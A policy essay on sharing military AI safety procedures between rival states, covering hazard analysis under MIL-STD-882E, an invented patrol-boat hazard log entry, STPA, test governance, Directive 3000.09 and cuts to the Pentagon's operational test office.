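# Sharing military AI safety procedures with rival states without the technical content

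## The proposal to share safety procedures with a rival

Militaries are building artificial intelligence (AI) into surveillance, early warning, decision support and weapons, and these systems sometimes act in ways that nobody intended. A state has reason to want few such failures in a rival's forces as well as its own, since it may suffer the consequences of either. One proposal is for a state to share the organizational side of its safety work with its rival (who records dangers, who approves tests, who hears about incidents) but withhold its engineering methods and the facts about its own systems.

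The main worry is that a government will mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an autonomous system that fires on another country's forces. That country must decide whether the rival's leaders meant the shots as a signal or whether something went wrong. Governments face the same doubt about human soldiers, who do not always act as their leaders wish, but autonomy makes it worse. A machine can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would never have ordered. If it has also lost its communication link, leaders cannot call it back.

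Accidents can also hurt people who have no part in the rivalry. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (Elmgren, 2025), a commentary from the US policy research institute RAND, warns of catastrophic accidents whose effects spread beyond China's borders. The Chinese government voiced related fears in its 2021 position paper on military AI, which lists strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

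### Basic terms

The *sharing state* is the state that passes on a safety procedure, and the *receiving state* is the rival that may adopt it. A *procedure* is a rule about who does what and when, what they record, and who must approve it. People can state a procedure without describing any particular system, as in "no system enters service until an officer outside the programme has signed the test report". A *technique* is an engineering method that changes or measures how a system behaves. Examples are robustness training, which exposes a model to distorted or hostile inputs to teach it to cope with them, and a test for unfamiliar inputs. *Technical content* means facts about a real system: its design, data, failure modes, test results and limits.

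A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to an accident. An *accident*, which US military documents call a "mishap", is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage, or an unintended use of force. Suppose an image classifier on a patrol drone confuses fishing boats with naval vessels in fog. That weakness is a hazard, and a shot at a fishing boat would be an accident. The weakness is also technical content, because an enemy who knew of it could exploit it. A state can therefore easily share a rule that every hazard must be recorded in writing, but not the record itself.

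### Why techniques are contested

A state could try to reduce its rival's accidents by sharing its best safety techniques, but many of these also make AI systems more capable. Elmgren gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Researchers pursue it largely to gain evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting designs were no safer, but they were more efficient, which helps developers who are short of computing hardware, including Chinese developers subject to US export controls.

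One reply is that China's researchers will find most of these methods anyway, so secrecy only delays them. Elmgren grants that this is partly true but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would still share some techniques, after weighing the effects of each. He argues that a method that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he suggests that the talks can move to "broader approaches to testing". His rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate both percentages before the transfer. In the interpretability case, for example, the gain in efficiency came from work that had a different purpose. A state that doubts its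 own estimates has a reason to begin with procedures. Elmgren also favors this approach, calling risk management protocols and incident reporting the safer subjects for engagement with China.

### The argument and its three premises

The case for sharing procedures rests on three premises:

1. A state can write down its safety procedures without technical content.
2. Procedures written in this way give the receiving state little military advantage.
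3. A receiving state that adopts them will have fewer accidents, even if it lacks the matching techniques.

If all three hold, the sharing state gains some protection against a rival's accidents while giving up little. Elmgren's commentary mostly addresses what the state gives up. It assumes that governments can separate nontechnical subjects from technical ones, and it offers no evidence on how many accidents sharing the nontechnical ones would prevent. Its examples are also largely civilian. They include general frameworks for managing AI risk, "if-then commitments" (promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability) and lessons from running a government safety institute. Applying the argument to weapons and military decision systems requires checking each premise for those systems.

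Some safety rules remain just as useful when facts about particular systems are removed, such as a requirement that someone outside the programme sign the test report. Other rules depend on those facts. An instruction to retest after any "significant change" is easy to share, but a receiving state can apply it well only if it knows which changes are significant, and that depends on how its systems fail. Researchers could test whether procedures can be separated from technical content by taking real hazard records, test policies and incident reporting rules, removing whatever describes a particular system, and checking whether an organization could still act on what remains. Some researchers are hopeful, including Bucknall and colleagues, who count shared protocols among the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals.

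A safety procedure can help a rival's forces even if it reveals no secrets. CNAS notes that making sure AI systems work as intended is part of fielding an effective military capability. An army that tests its weapons properly has better weapons as well as fewer accidents.

Elmgren also concedes that sharing what he calls "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage the other side to drive faster. A military that trusts its AI more will put it to more uses, some of them dangerous, and he accepts that engagement on certain nontechnical subjects could have the same effect. The United States faced a similar concern with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It shared them with the Soviet Union but declined to share them with Pakistan, partly because US officials feared that Pakistan, with firmer control over its weapons, would keep them at higher readiness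 and so raise the overall risk.

Suppose new procedures cut accidents per hour of operation by a quarter. If the receiving state then runs its systems for a third more hours, it will have about as many accidents as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). It will have more if the extra hours go to riskier missions. Accidents also differ in severity, and a single one in a nuclear early-warning system could do more harm than a great many in logistics.

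The seriousness of the concession depends on what currently limits the receiving state's use of AI. If the main limit is fear of accidents, safer practice will lead the state to use AI more. If it is already fielding systems as fast as it can build them, better procedures will mostly make those systems safer. CNAS leans towards the second picture, arguing that militaries tend to put keeping up with adversaries ahead of safety. That makes the concession less worrying, but it also casts doubt on the claim about accidents, because a military that ranks safety second may adopt a procedure on paper and ignore it under pressure.

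The best historical evidence on whether sharing safety procedures gives a rival a military advantage comes from the space programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia. They exchanged safety assessments about spacecraft while their governments guarded related military technology, and the record shows what each side was willing to share and what it withheld.

Sharing procedures alone could reduce accidents because some failures are organizational. CNAS expects competition to tempt militaries into shortening their tests, and a rule that takes the decision to field a system away from the people in a hurry addresses that problem. But such a rule may not do much for machine learning without the techniques behind it. These systems often perform well in the laboratory and then fail when conditions change. A review board can demand proof that a system copes with unfamiliar conditions,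 but if the engineers have no sound way of measuring this, the board will receive a signed assurance with little evidence behind it.

Civil aviation offers evidence on whether safety procedures help when shared without the technical content. China and Russia both adopted international rules on managing safety, and outsiders can compare those rules with the two countries' flight safety records. But airlines differ from armies, and they share much of their technology across borders, so it is hard to credit the rules alone for any improvement. Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety transfers is also relevant because it examines how much know-how a state can pass on without close technical contact.

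### Earlier proposals for military AI

The idea of sharing procedures grew out of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to lower the risk of a war neither wants. Examples include giving notice of an exercise and opening a communication line. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a leaders' hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and provided for regular consultation.

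CNAS applied this tradition to military AI and came close to the present proposal. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments could counter the temptation to cut testing short by publicly stressing the importance of testing, being more open about their test processes, promoting international test standards and sharing civilian research on AI safety. They offered these as ideas for further study and did not endorse any of them. They also cautioned that a government can announce principles without having a bureaucracy that carries them out, which is an argument for exchanging procedures instead of declarations.

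Exchanging safety procedures might do some good even if the receiving state adopts none of them, provided that it learns how the sharing state really works. In the CNAS account, each side rushes because it believes the other is rushing. If each can see that the other tests its systems, both have less reason to skip their own tests. Sheehan likewise separates making each country's systems safer from making each country more aware of the other's practices. He argues that with no information, leaders on both sides will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. He does not expect them to trust what they hear, but he thinks a long conversation reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

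The record of confidence-building measures is only modestly encouraging. CNAS notes that agreements between India and China did not prevent the border clashes of 2020, although they probably kept the death toll down because both sides mostly avoided firearms. Elmgren points to the nuclear case, where earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made later cooperation possible, and the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. On that view, even routine exchanges about procedures may be worthwhile because they help experts on both sides get to know each other.

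### Channels between the United States and China in late 2026

The two governments agreed to establish an official dialogue on AI after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September round as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to Lonergan, US officials proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI at a meeting that month between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. At their Washington summit later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange of views by November. Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures because they include no means of enforcement or verification.

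The plans for the dialogue include something close to an exchange of procedures. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That wording fits commercial laboratories' products better than weapons. The incident channel might in principle carry news of a military accident, but a week after the speech EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

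Chinese and American military officials hold separate talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. On November 2 and 3, defence officials from both countries held their annual working group on the subject in Washington. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), covers practical ways to communicate and reduce risk but does not mention AI.

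Trump and Xi have come closest to joining the two subjects. After they met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no reference to military use. Even in Bessent's version, the understanding limits what AI systems may do but leaves each military to decide how to test them, who reviews the results and what happens after an accident. Neither government has described any of its channels as covering those questions.

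The remaining option is unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, between experts who hold no government post. CNAS reported in 2021 that academics from different countries were already holding such talks on military AI, and Sheehan recommends them for less sensitive subjects. A safety procedure without technical content should count as one. Experts could exchange and criticize these procedures without waiting for either defence ministry, but neither ministry would be obliged to use them.

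## Hazard analysis and the hazard log

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause an accident and what to do about it. The results go into a hazard log, a running record of each known hazard, its causes, its controls, the evidence that the controls work and the person who accepted the remaining risk. US weapons programmes take their method from the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012).

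The standard is already close to what the proposal asks a state to share. It explains how to handle hazards in any defence system without giving facts about a particular one. The department has cleared it for public release, so a rival can download it. Following one hazard through the method shows what else a receiving state would need.

### The steps of the method

The programme manager (the official responsible for developing the system) and the contractor first write a plan for how they will handle hazards and how risks will be formally accepted. They also set up the log, which both the contractor and the government must be able to access.

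Analysts then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the human-machine interfaces, the intended use and the operating environment. They also consult accident records and lessons from similar systems. A military with decades of such records will start with a longer list of hazards than a newcomer following the same instructions.

Each hazard gets two ratings. Severity describes how bad the accident could be, and meeting any one criterion in a row is enough:

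| Severity | Death or injury | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs working days | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
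| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

No column covers a diplomatic crisis or a military response. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft strays over a border, harms nobody and flies home intact, but the neighbouring state puts its forces on alert. The event would rate as Negligible, although accidents of this kind are a main reason to care about a rival's safety practice. A 2023 amendment, Change 1, added a definition of civilian harm, but *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists no changes on escalation. The standard allows programmes to use adapted scales with formal approval, so a state worried about escalation could propose a column for it.

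The second rating is probability. Analysts combine it with severity to find the risk level:

| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
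| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): the hazard is gone | None | None | None | None |

Measured accident rates are preferable, but where none exist, analysts rely on the verbal descriptions. Either way, they need to specify a period of exposure, because a risk that is remote in one voyage may be probable over twenty years. *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the safety rules of Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, requires every entry to state that period.

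Next the team chooses controls. The standard lists five kinds, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design to make the accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add a safety device that interrupts the chain of events.
4. Add a warning device.
5. Rely on signs, operating instructions, training and protective equipment.

Operating instructions belong to the fifth and last kind of measure because they work only if people follow them under pressure, and a team should avoid relying on that kind alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. The low rank applies to instructions to the crew, not to organizational procedures such as the ranking itself, so it is not a reason against sharing those procedures. The ranking steers engineers towards a design change, which they must have the skill to make. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E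 Compliance* (2025), a paper on applying a car industry standard to military vehicles, notes that MIL-STD-882 offers little detail on specific ways to reduce risk.

The team must then verify that each control is in place and show that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. The team records the evidence in the log.

Some risk usually remains, and a named official must accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. Under the rule in force in 2015, according to a briefing from NDIA (2015), a US defence industry association, the programme manager accepted Medium and Low risks, a program executive officer (who oversees a group of programmes) accepted Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepted High ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree. The Pentagon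 has since announced that program executive officers will become "portfolio acquisition executives", with more freedom to take calculated risks and deliver weapons quickly, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*. If they still accept Serious risks, each will be responsible for both safety and speed.

A risk acceptance covers only a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment, according to an earlier NDIA briefing. The programme office therefore keeps the log for as long as the system exists. If accident reports or user complaints show that a risk is higher than the level recorded in the log, someone has to accept it again.

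### Why software gets a level of rigour

The probability scale suits parts that wear out. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps, count the failures and estimate how often others will fail. Conventional software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, which cause failures only on particular inputs. Most military software is also written for one application, so failure records from another program are a poor guide. The Department of Defense standard therefore does not let analysts rely on severity and probability alone for software.

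Instead, it sets a *level of rigour*, the amount of analysis and testing that engineers must do before they can have enough confidence in the software. The level depends on how severe the accident could be and how much control the software has. Each pairing yields a criticality index, from 1 (most demanding) to 5:

| Control held by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
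|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no safeguard can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
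| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work. If a team skips required tasks, the log must show a High risk at index 1 and a Serious risk at index 2. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

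Machine learning undermines this arrangement because reading a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. The code is mostly multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Nagy and Sivapragasam, US Navy safety engineers, concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021) that a team probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function. Testing every input would also take too long, even for small systems. One question they left open was what it means to analyse a design that its developer only partly understands.

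They recommended giving the AI less control, which moves it down the table to a less demanding index. For a Catastrophic hazard, the best achievable index is 2, and only if something else must complete the AI's command and there are independent safeguards. They tested their approach on a fictional system based on real Navy research, in which two robots used image recognition to find the intended recipient of a dangerous package. The tests included rain, clutter and bystanders who resembled the recipient.

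### Official guidance on AI hazards

A working group from the US armed services has been reviewing MIL-STD-882E since 2021. It first considered replacing the standard with a non-government one, but only one of 31 candidates looked viable. Hales reports that the group rejected that one too, partly because its criteria for tracking hazards were insufficient. By October 2024 technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard, and a new edition, 882F, was to follow if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved (DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*). In May 2026 the test centre's rules still relied on the 2012 edition with its 2023 amendment. An international alternative, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025), is in draft and covers system safety in complex defence programmes. Two rivals might find an international text easier to adopt than one side's military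 standard.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives more specific advice on AI. It lists mistaken target identification among the causes of accidents, and one of its concerns about autonomy is that the data a system meets on a mission may differ from its training data. Its main remedy is the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which a person or a simple, predictable program reviews the AI's planned action and can stop it. Engineers can verify such a program by ordinary means even if they cannot verify the AI. The guide also warns that a system's validation no longer holds if the system keeps learning afterward.

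The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, gives similar guidance. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) acknowledges that the risks of AI are hard to quantify and that nobody can test a system in every foreseeable condition. It recommends models that stay fixed after training, a defined range of operating conditions, and conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. It also says developers should state how uncertain their risk figures are and keep looking for evidence against their safety claims after the system enters service.

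Both governments publish this advice, so rivals already have the general idea of placing a simple monitor around an AI system. They still have to decide which of their own systems need one and what it should watch for.

### A hazard log entry for a patrol boat

The example here is a hypothetical uncrewed boat that patrols a coast and photographs foreign naval craft. A camera feeds an image classifier, and when the classifier labels a vessel as a naval craft, the autonomy software steers towards it. In rough seas the classifier mislabels a fishing boat as a naval craft, and the patrol boat closes on it. The entry below is invented, including its test results, but most of its fields come from the standard.

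| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Classifier labels a fishing boat as a naval craft, and the patrol boat steers towards it |
| Exposure | Autonomous patrols during one boat's service life |
| Causes | Spray and hull motion blur the picture; waves hide the lower hull; training images included few fishing boats in rough water |
| Possible accident | Collision that kills members of the fishing crew |
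| Initial rating | Catastrophic, Occasional (1C): High |
| Rejected control | Remove automatic approaches altogether; rejected because the mission depends on them |
| Selected controls | Design change: no approach begins until an operator approves it. Safety device: a separate radar monitor in conventional code stops the boat 200 metres from any vessel. Warning: an alarm sounds if the target's length on radar does not fit its label. Training: operators check the live picture and the vessel's radio identification before approving |
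| Evidence | Classifier mislabelled 1% of fishing boats in calm water and 12% in rough water. Engineers reviewed the monitor's code. In 300 staged approaches, 100 of them in rough water, the monitor stopped the boat every time |
| Software criticality | Classifier and steering function: index 1 before controls, index 2 after |
| Residual rating | Catastrophic, Remote (1D): Serious |
| Accepting authority | Program executive officer, with the agreement of the user representative |
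| Status | Open and under monitoring. Acceptance covers the current model, the trial area and waves up to 3 metres. A new model, new waters or any unplanned approach triggers a review |

Severity stays at Catastrophic because a collision could still kill someone. The controls lower only the probability, and most of that reduction comes from the radar monitor. If the team had relied mainly on the operator, the test centre's rules would have limited how much reduction it could claim. Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and does not allow a probability rating below level C for a major control that depends on a person. Arnold uses its own risk matrix, but on the standard's matrix a Catastrophic hazard at level C would remain High.

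The radar monitor stops the boat whether the nearby vessel is a trawler, a warship or a yacht, and whatever the reason for the classifier's mistake, so its designers do not need to understand the neural network. This supports the third premise, that a receiving state could reduce accidents without the sharing state's AI techniques. A rule that prioritises safety devices over training leads engineers towards such a monitor, which they can build with ordinary marine engineering.

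The completed entry, however, would reveal to an enemy that rough water defeats the classifier and that the boat stops at 200 metres. Good record-keeping increases the danger, because Arnold requires entries that a reviewer with little or no knowledge of the system can follow, and a foreign intelligence officer could follow them just as easily.

### What analysts must know about the classifier

Whoever listed the causes in this entry had to know that classifiers often fail on images unlike those in their training data, and to suspect that rough water produces such images. The standard did not supply these causes. An analyst who had worked only with engines and electronics might have written "camera fault" and asked for a second camera, which would also have sent the classifier blurred images.

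Public documents can supply part of this knowledge. The American guide lists the mismatch between training and mission data, so a receiving state can add it to a checklist without help from a rival. Its analysts would still have to find out which conditions cause errors in their own classifier, which requires test images, sea trials and people who can interpret the results. The sharing state's log could help them decide what to test, though a network with different training data might handle rough water well and fail in low sun.

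The probability rating is harder still, because a classifier's error rate depends on where the patrol boat operates. Engineers can measure that rate, which they can't do for most conventional software, but a number put back into the matrix would hold only for the conditions it assumes. Suppose that one in ten encounters with fishing boats takes place in rough water. With the invented results above, the classifier will mislabel about 2.1 percent of the boats (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12%). If the navy moves the patrol boat to a stormier coast where half the encounters are in rough water, the same software will mislabel 6.5 percent, about three times the earlier rate.

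This is why the limits in the status field are important. An officer accepts the risk for one coast only, so the log should require a new decision when the boat moves to another. People can state and enforce this rule without knowing anything about neural networks. It fails if nobody realizes that sea conditions matter, because the entry will then set no limit on them.

The monitor's failure rate is also uncertain. After 100 rough-water trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Waves also reflect radar, and can hide a small wooden hull from the monitor in the same weather that confuses the camera. Multiplying the camera's and monitor's failure rates as though they were independent would therefore make the boat look safer than it is. A Remote rating rests partly on engineering judgement, and two competent teams could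 disagree about it.

### System-theoretic process analysis

In some methods of hazard analysis, analysts list a system's parts and consider how each could fail. In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, a paper from the US space programme, Morris and Massie warn against relying on these methods for the safety of a whole system. A design flaw or a bad interaction can create a hazard even when every part works as intended. One common method, failure modes and effects analysis, also assumes that a part receives correct inputs in a suitable environment, but the patrol boat's classifier has neither in rough seas. Morris and Massie recommend starting with the system as a whole and then examining individual failures.

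System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, showing the commands going down and the information coming back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some situation. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

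The third step asks the same four questions about every command. For the patrol boat they might yield these answers:

- *Could leaving out the command cause harm?* The monitor gives no order to stop as the boat nears another vessel.
- *Could giving it cause harm?* The autonomy software orders an approach to a fishing boat.
- *Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?* The stop order arrives when the boat is moving too fast to obey it in time.
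- *Could it end too soon or last too long?* The boat continues its approach after the operator has withdrawn approval.

None of these answers requires knowing how the classifier works. They also lead directly to the safety rule that the boat must not come within 200 metres of any vessel, regardless of its label. A team that knew nothing about spray and training images could still come up with the radar monitor.

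The questions also help find hazards that a search for classifier errors would miss. For example, if the classifier correctly identifies a warship and the boat approaches as designed, the warship's captain could still take the approach for an attack and open fire, even though nothing has malfunctioned. For a state worried about escalation, this may be a more serious hazard than a classifier error. An operator might also receive so many requests that approving them becomes a habit, which weakens a control that looks sound in the log.

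The fourth step requires more technical knowledge. To explain why the software might order an approach to a fishing boat, analysts have to ask why it classified the boat as a naval craft, which again means examining spray, waves and training data. STPA leads them to this question but does not answer it. It also produces no probabilities, so a team that needs a risk level for MIL-STD-882E must find the evidence elsewhere. Analysts using STPA therefore need less knowledge of the model to find hazards and set limits on the system, but about as much to explain the model's errors and measure how often they happen.

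STPA supplies hazards and safety rules for the log. Arnold's 2026 rules recommend considering STPA, alongside older techniques, for hazards in software and control systems. The four questions may be more useful than the risk matrix to a receiving state with few machine-learning specialists, because its engineers can answer many of them from a diagram of their own system. The engineers would have good reason to keep that diagram secret, because it shows who can stop the boat and which communication link those people depend on.

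## Test governance and independent review

The engineers who built the patrol boat's radar monitor and the officers waiting for the boat all want tests to show that the monitor works. Test governance limits how much those hopes can influence the result by setting rules on what a programme must test, who decides whether the system passed and what triggers a retest. In independent review, people who do not answer to those building or fielding the system also examine the evidence. Both consist mostly of rules about people, so they look easy to share, and the United States and the United Kingdom have already published many of theirs.

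### From test plan to fielding decision

A test plan states the conditions, the number of trials and the pass mark, which someone has to set before the tests begin. Suppose the navy wants the radar monitor to fail in fewer than 1 percent of rough-water approaches. It would need about 300 faultless trials, by the same rule of thumb that gave a ceiling of about 3 percent after 100. If nobody has written down the 1 percent target, the programme can stop after 100 trials and announce that 3 percent was good enough.

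Repeating a test can also produce a false pass. Suppose a monitor fails on 3 percent of approaches and must get through 100 approaches without a failure to pass. Its chance of passing is about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the team can run the test ten times without improving the monitor, the chance of at least one pass is about 39 percent. A reviewer who sees only the successful run will think the monitor is safer than it is. A rule requiring the team to record every attempt prevents this, and a receiving state could adopt it without learning anything about radar or neural networks. The state would still need someone who knows enough statistics to choose the number of trials.

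The builder should not set the pass mark alone. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for NASA, the US space agency. The part of NASA acquiring a spacecraft decides how much risk it will accept and agrees with the supplier on what evidence will be enough. A review at the end of each phase then determines whether the project may continue. Because the project needs approval to continue, a reviewer with doubts can withhold approval and does not have to order a halt.

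When the fielding decision is made, the file should hold the approved plan, the results of every attempt, the reviewers' objections and the signed decision with its limits. It should also identify the exact version of the model and its training data, because a retrained network may behave differently even if the rest of the boat is unchanged.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated them. The patrol boat falls outside it because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. If the navy mounted a gun on the boat and let the software choose targets at sea, the boat would probably need approval from three senior officials, twice:

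| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Some of what they verify | The design leaves room for human judgement over the use of force; plans exist for realistic tests; lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Tests have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including enemy action; operators can understand it and switch it off; someone is monitoring changes in environment, data and use; lawyers have completed a full review |

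These officials are outside the programme, but they and everyone in the working group that advises them work for the department that wants the weapon.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The programme should document why it qualifies for an exemption before development and again before fielding.

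An approved weapon needs a new senior review if it changes so much that it no longer fits the original approval. The directive lists five kinds of change that can have this effect. The examples in the table are invented:

| What changes | Example on an armed patrol boat | What the navy must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers retrain the classifier | Whether its errors have moved to new conditions |
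| Mission | The boat escorts merchant ships instead of guarding a harbour | What traffic it will meet |
| Environment | The boat moves to a stormier coast | How waves affect the classifier |
| Targets | Commanders add small, fast boats | How closely these resemble civilian craft |
| Enemy countermeasures | An enemy disguises its vessels | Which disguises work |

Smaller changes after the first operational tests still require further testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

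A state could share the first column with anyone, but a receiving state needs the knowledge in the last column to tell which changes are substantial. Without that knowledge, it could adopt a stricter rule and retest after every change. This would take more time, and the state might abandon the rule in a war in which its forces update their software every week.

The directive also gives no numerical standard for passing. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. One under secretary oversees research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A rival can therefore learn who approves a system but not what test results approval requires.

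Some of the published rules would make a rival's weapons more effective as well as safer. For example, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. Quick reprogramming helps engineers correct dangerous behaviour and helps the military adapt when an enemy changes tactics.

Any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the department first issued the directive, that no weapon had yet needed senior review. An outsider with only the directive's text could not tell whether nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified or the exemptions had covered every proposal.

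### The Pentagon's operational test office

Directive 3000.09 gives an important role in testing to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The director sets standards for these tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates the systems on the office's oversight list. The office reports its findings to Congress, so a military service cannot simply withhold an unfavourable result.

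Congress created the test office in 1983. The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, notes that troops had earlier received inadequately tested M16 rifles, which failed in combat. A rival that copied the office might likewise avoid issuing its troops a faulty rifle, which counts against the second premise.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. POGO gives different totals, 251 and 152, but both sets of figures show a drop of more than a third. By the letter's figures, there were about two programmes for each civilian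 post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards, although the office also has military staff.

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), staff who assess individual programmes said they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stopped contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of its secure rooms for handling classified information. The reorganization also abolished the senior civilian deputies. According to Warren's letter, their rank had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

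Programmes on the faster acquisition route receive even less scrutiny. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that in February DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing on every route, but DOT&E evaluates only the systems it oversees. An autonomous weapon on the faster route could therefore be subject to every testing rule without DOT&E checking the results. GAO has asked whether oversight of these programmes needs to be explicitly required. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload.

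The public has also lost easy access to the results. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department described the removal as a measure to strengthen operational security. POGO argues that it appears to violate federal law, and found in mid-August that the reports were still on the website for people who knew where to find them. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a protest from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who called transparency about major weapons one of the office's most important functions.

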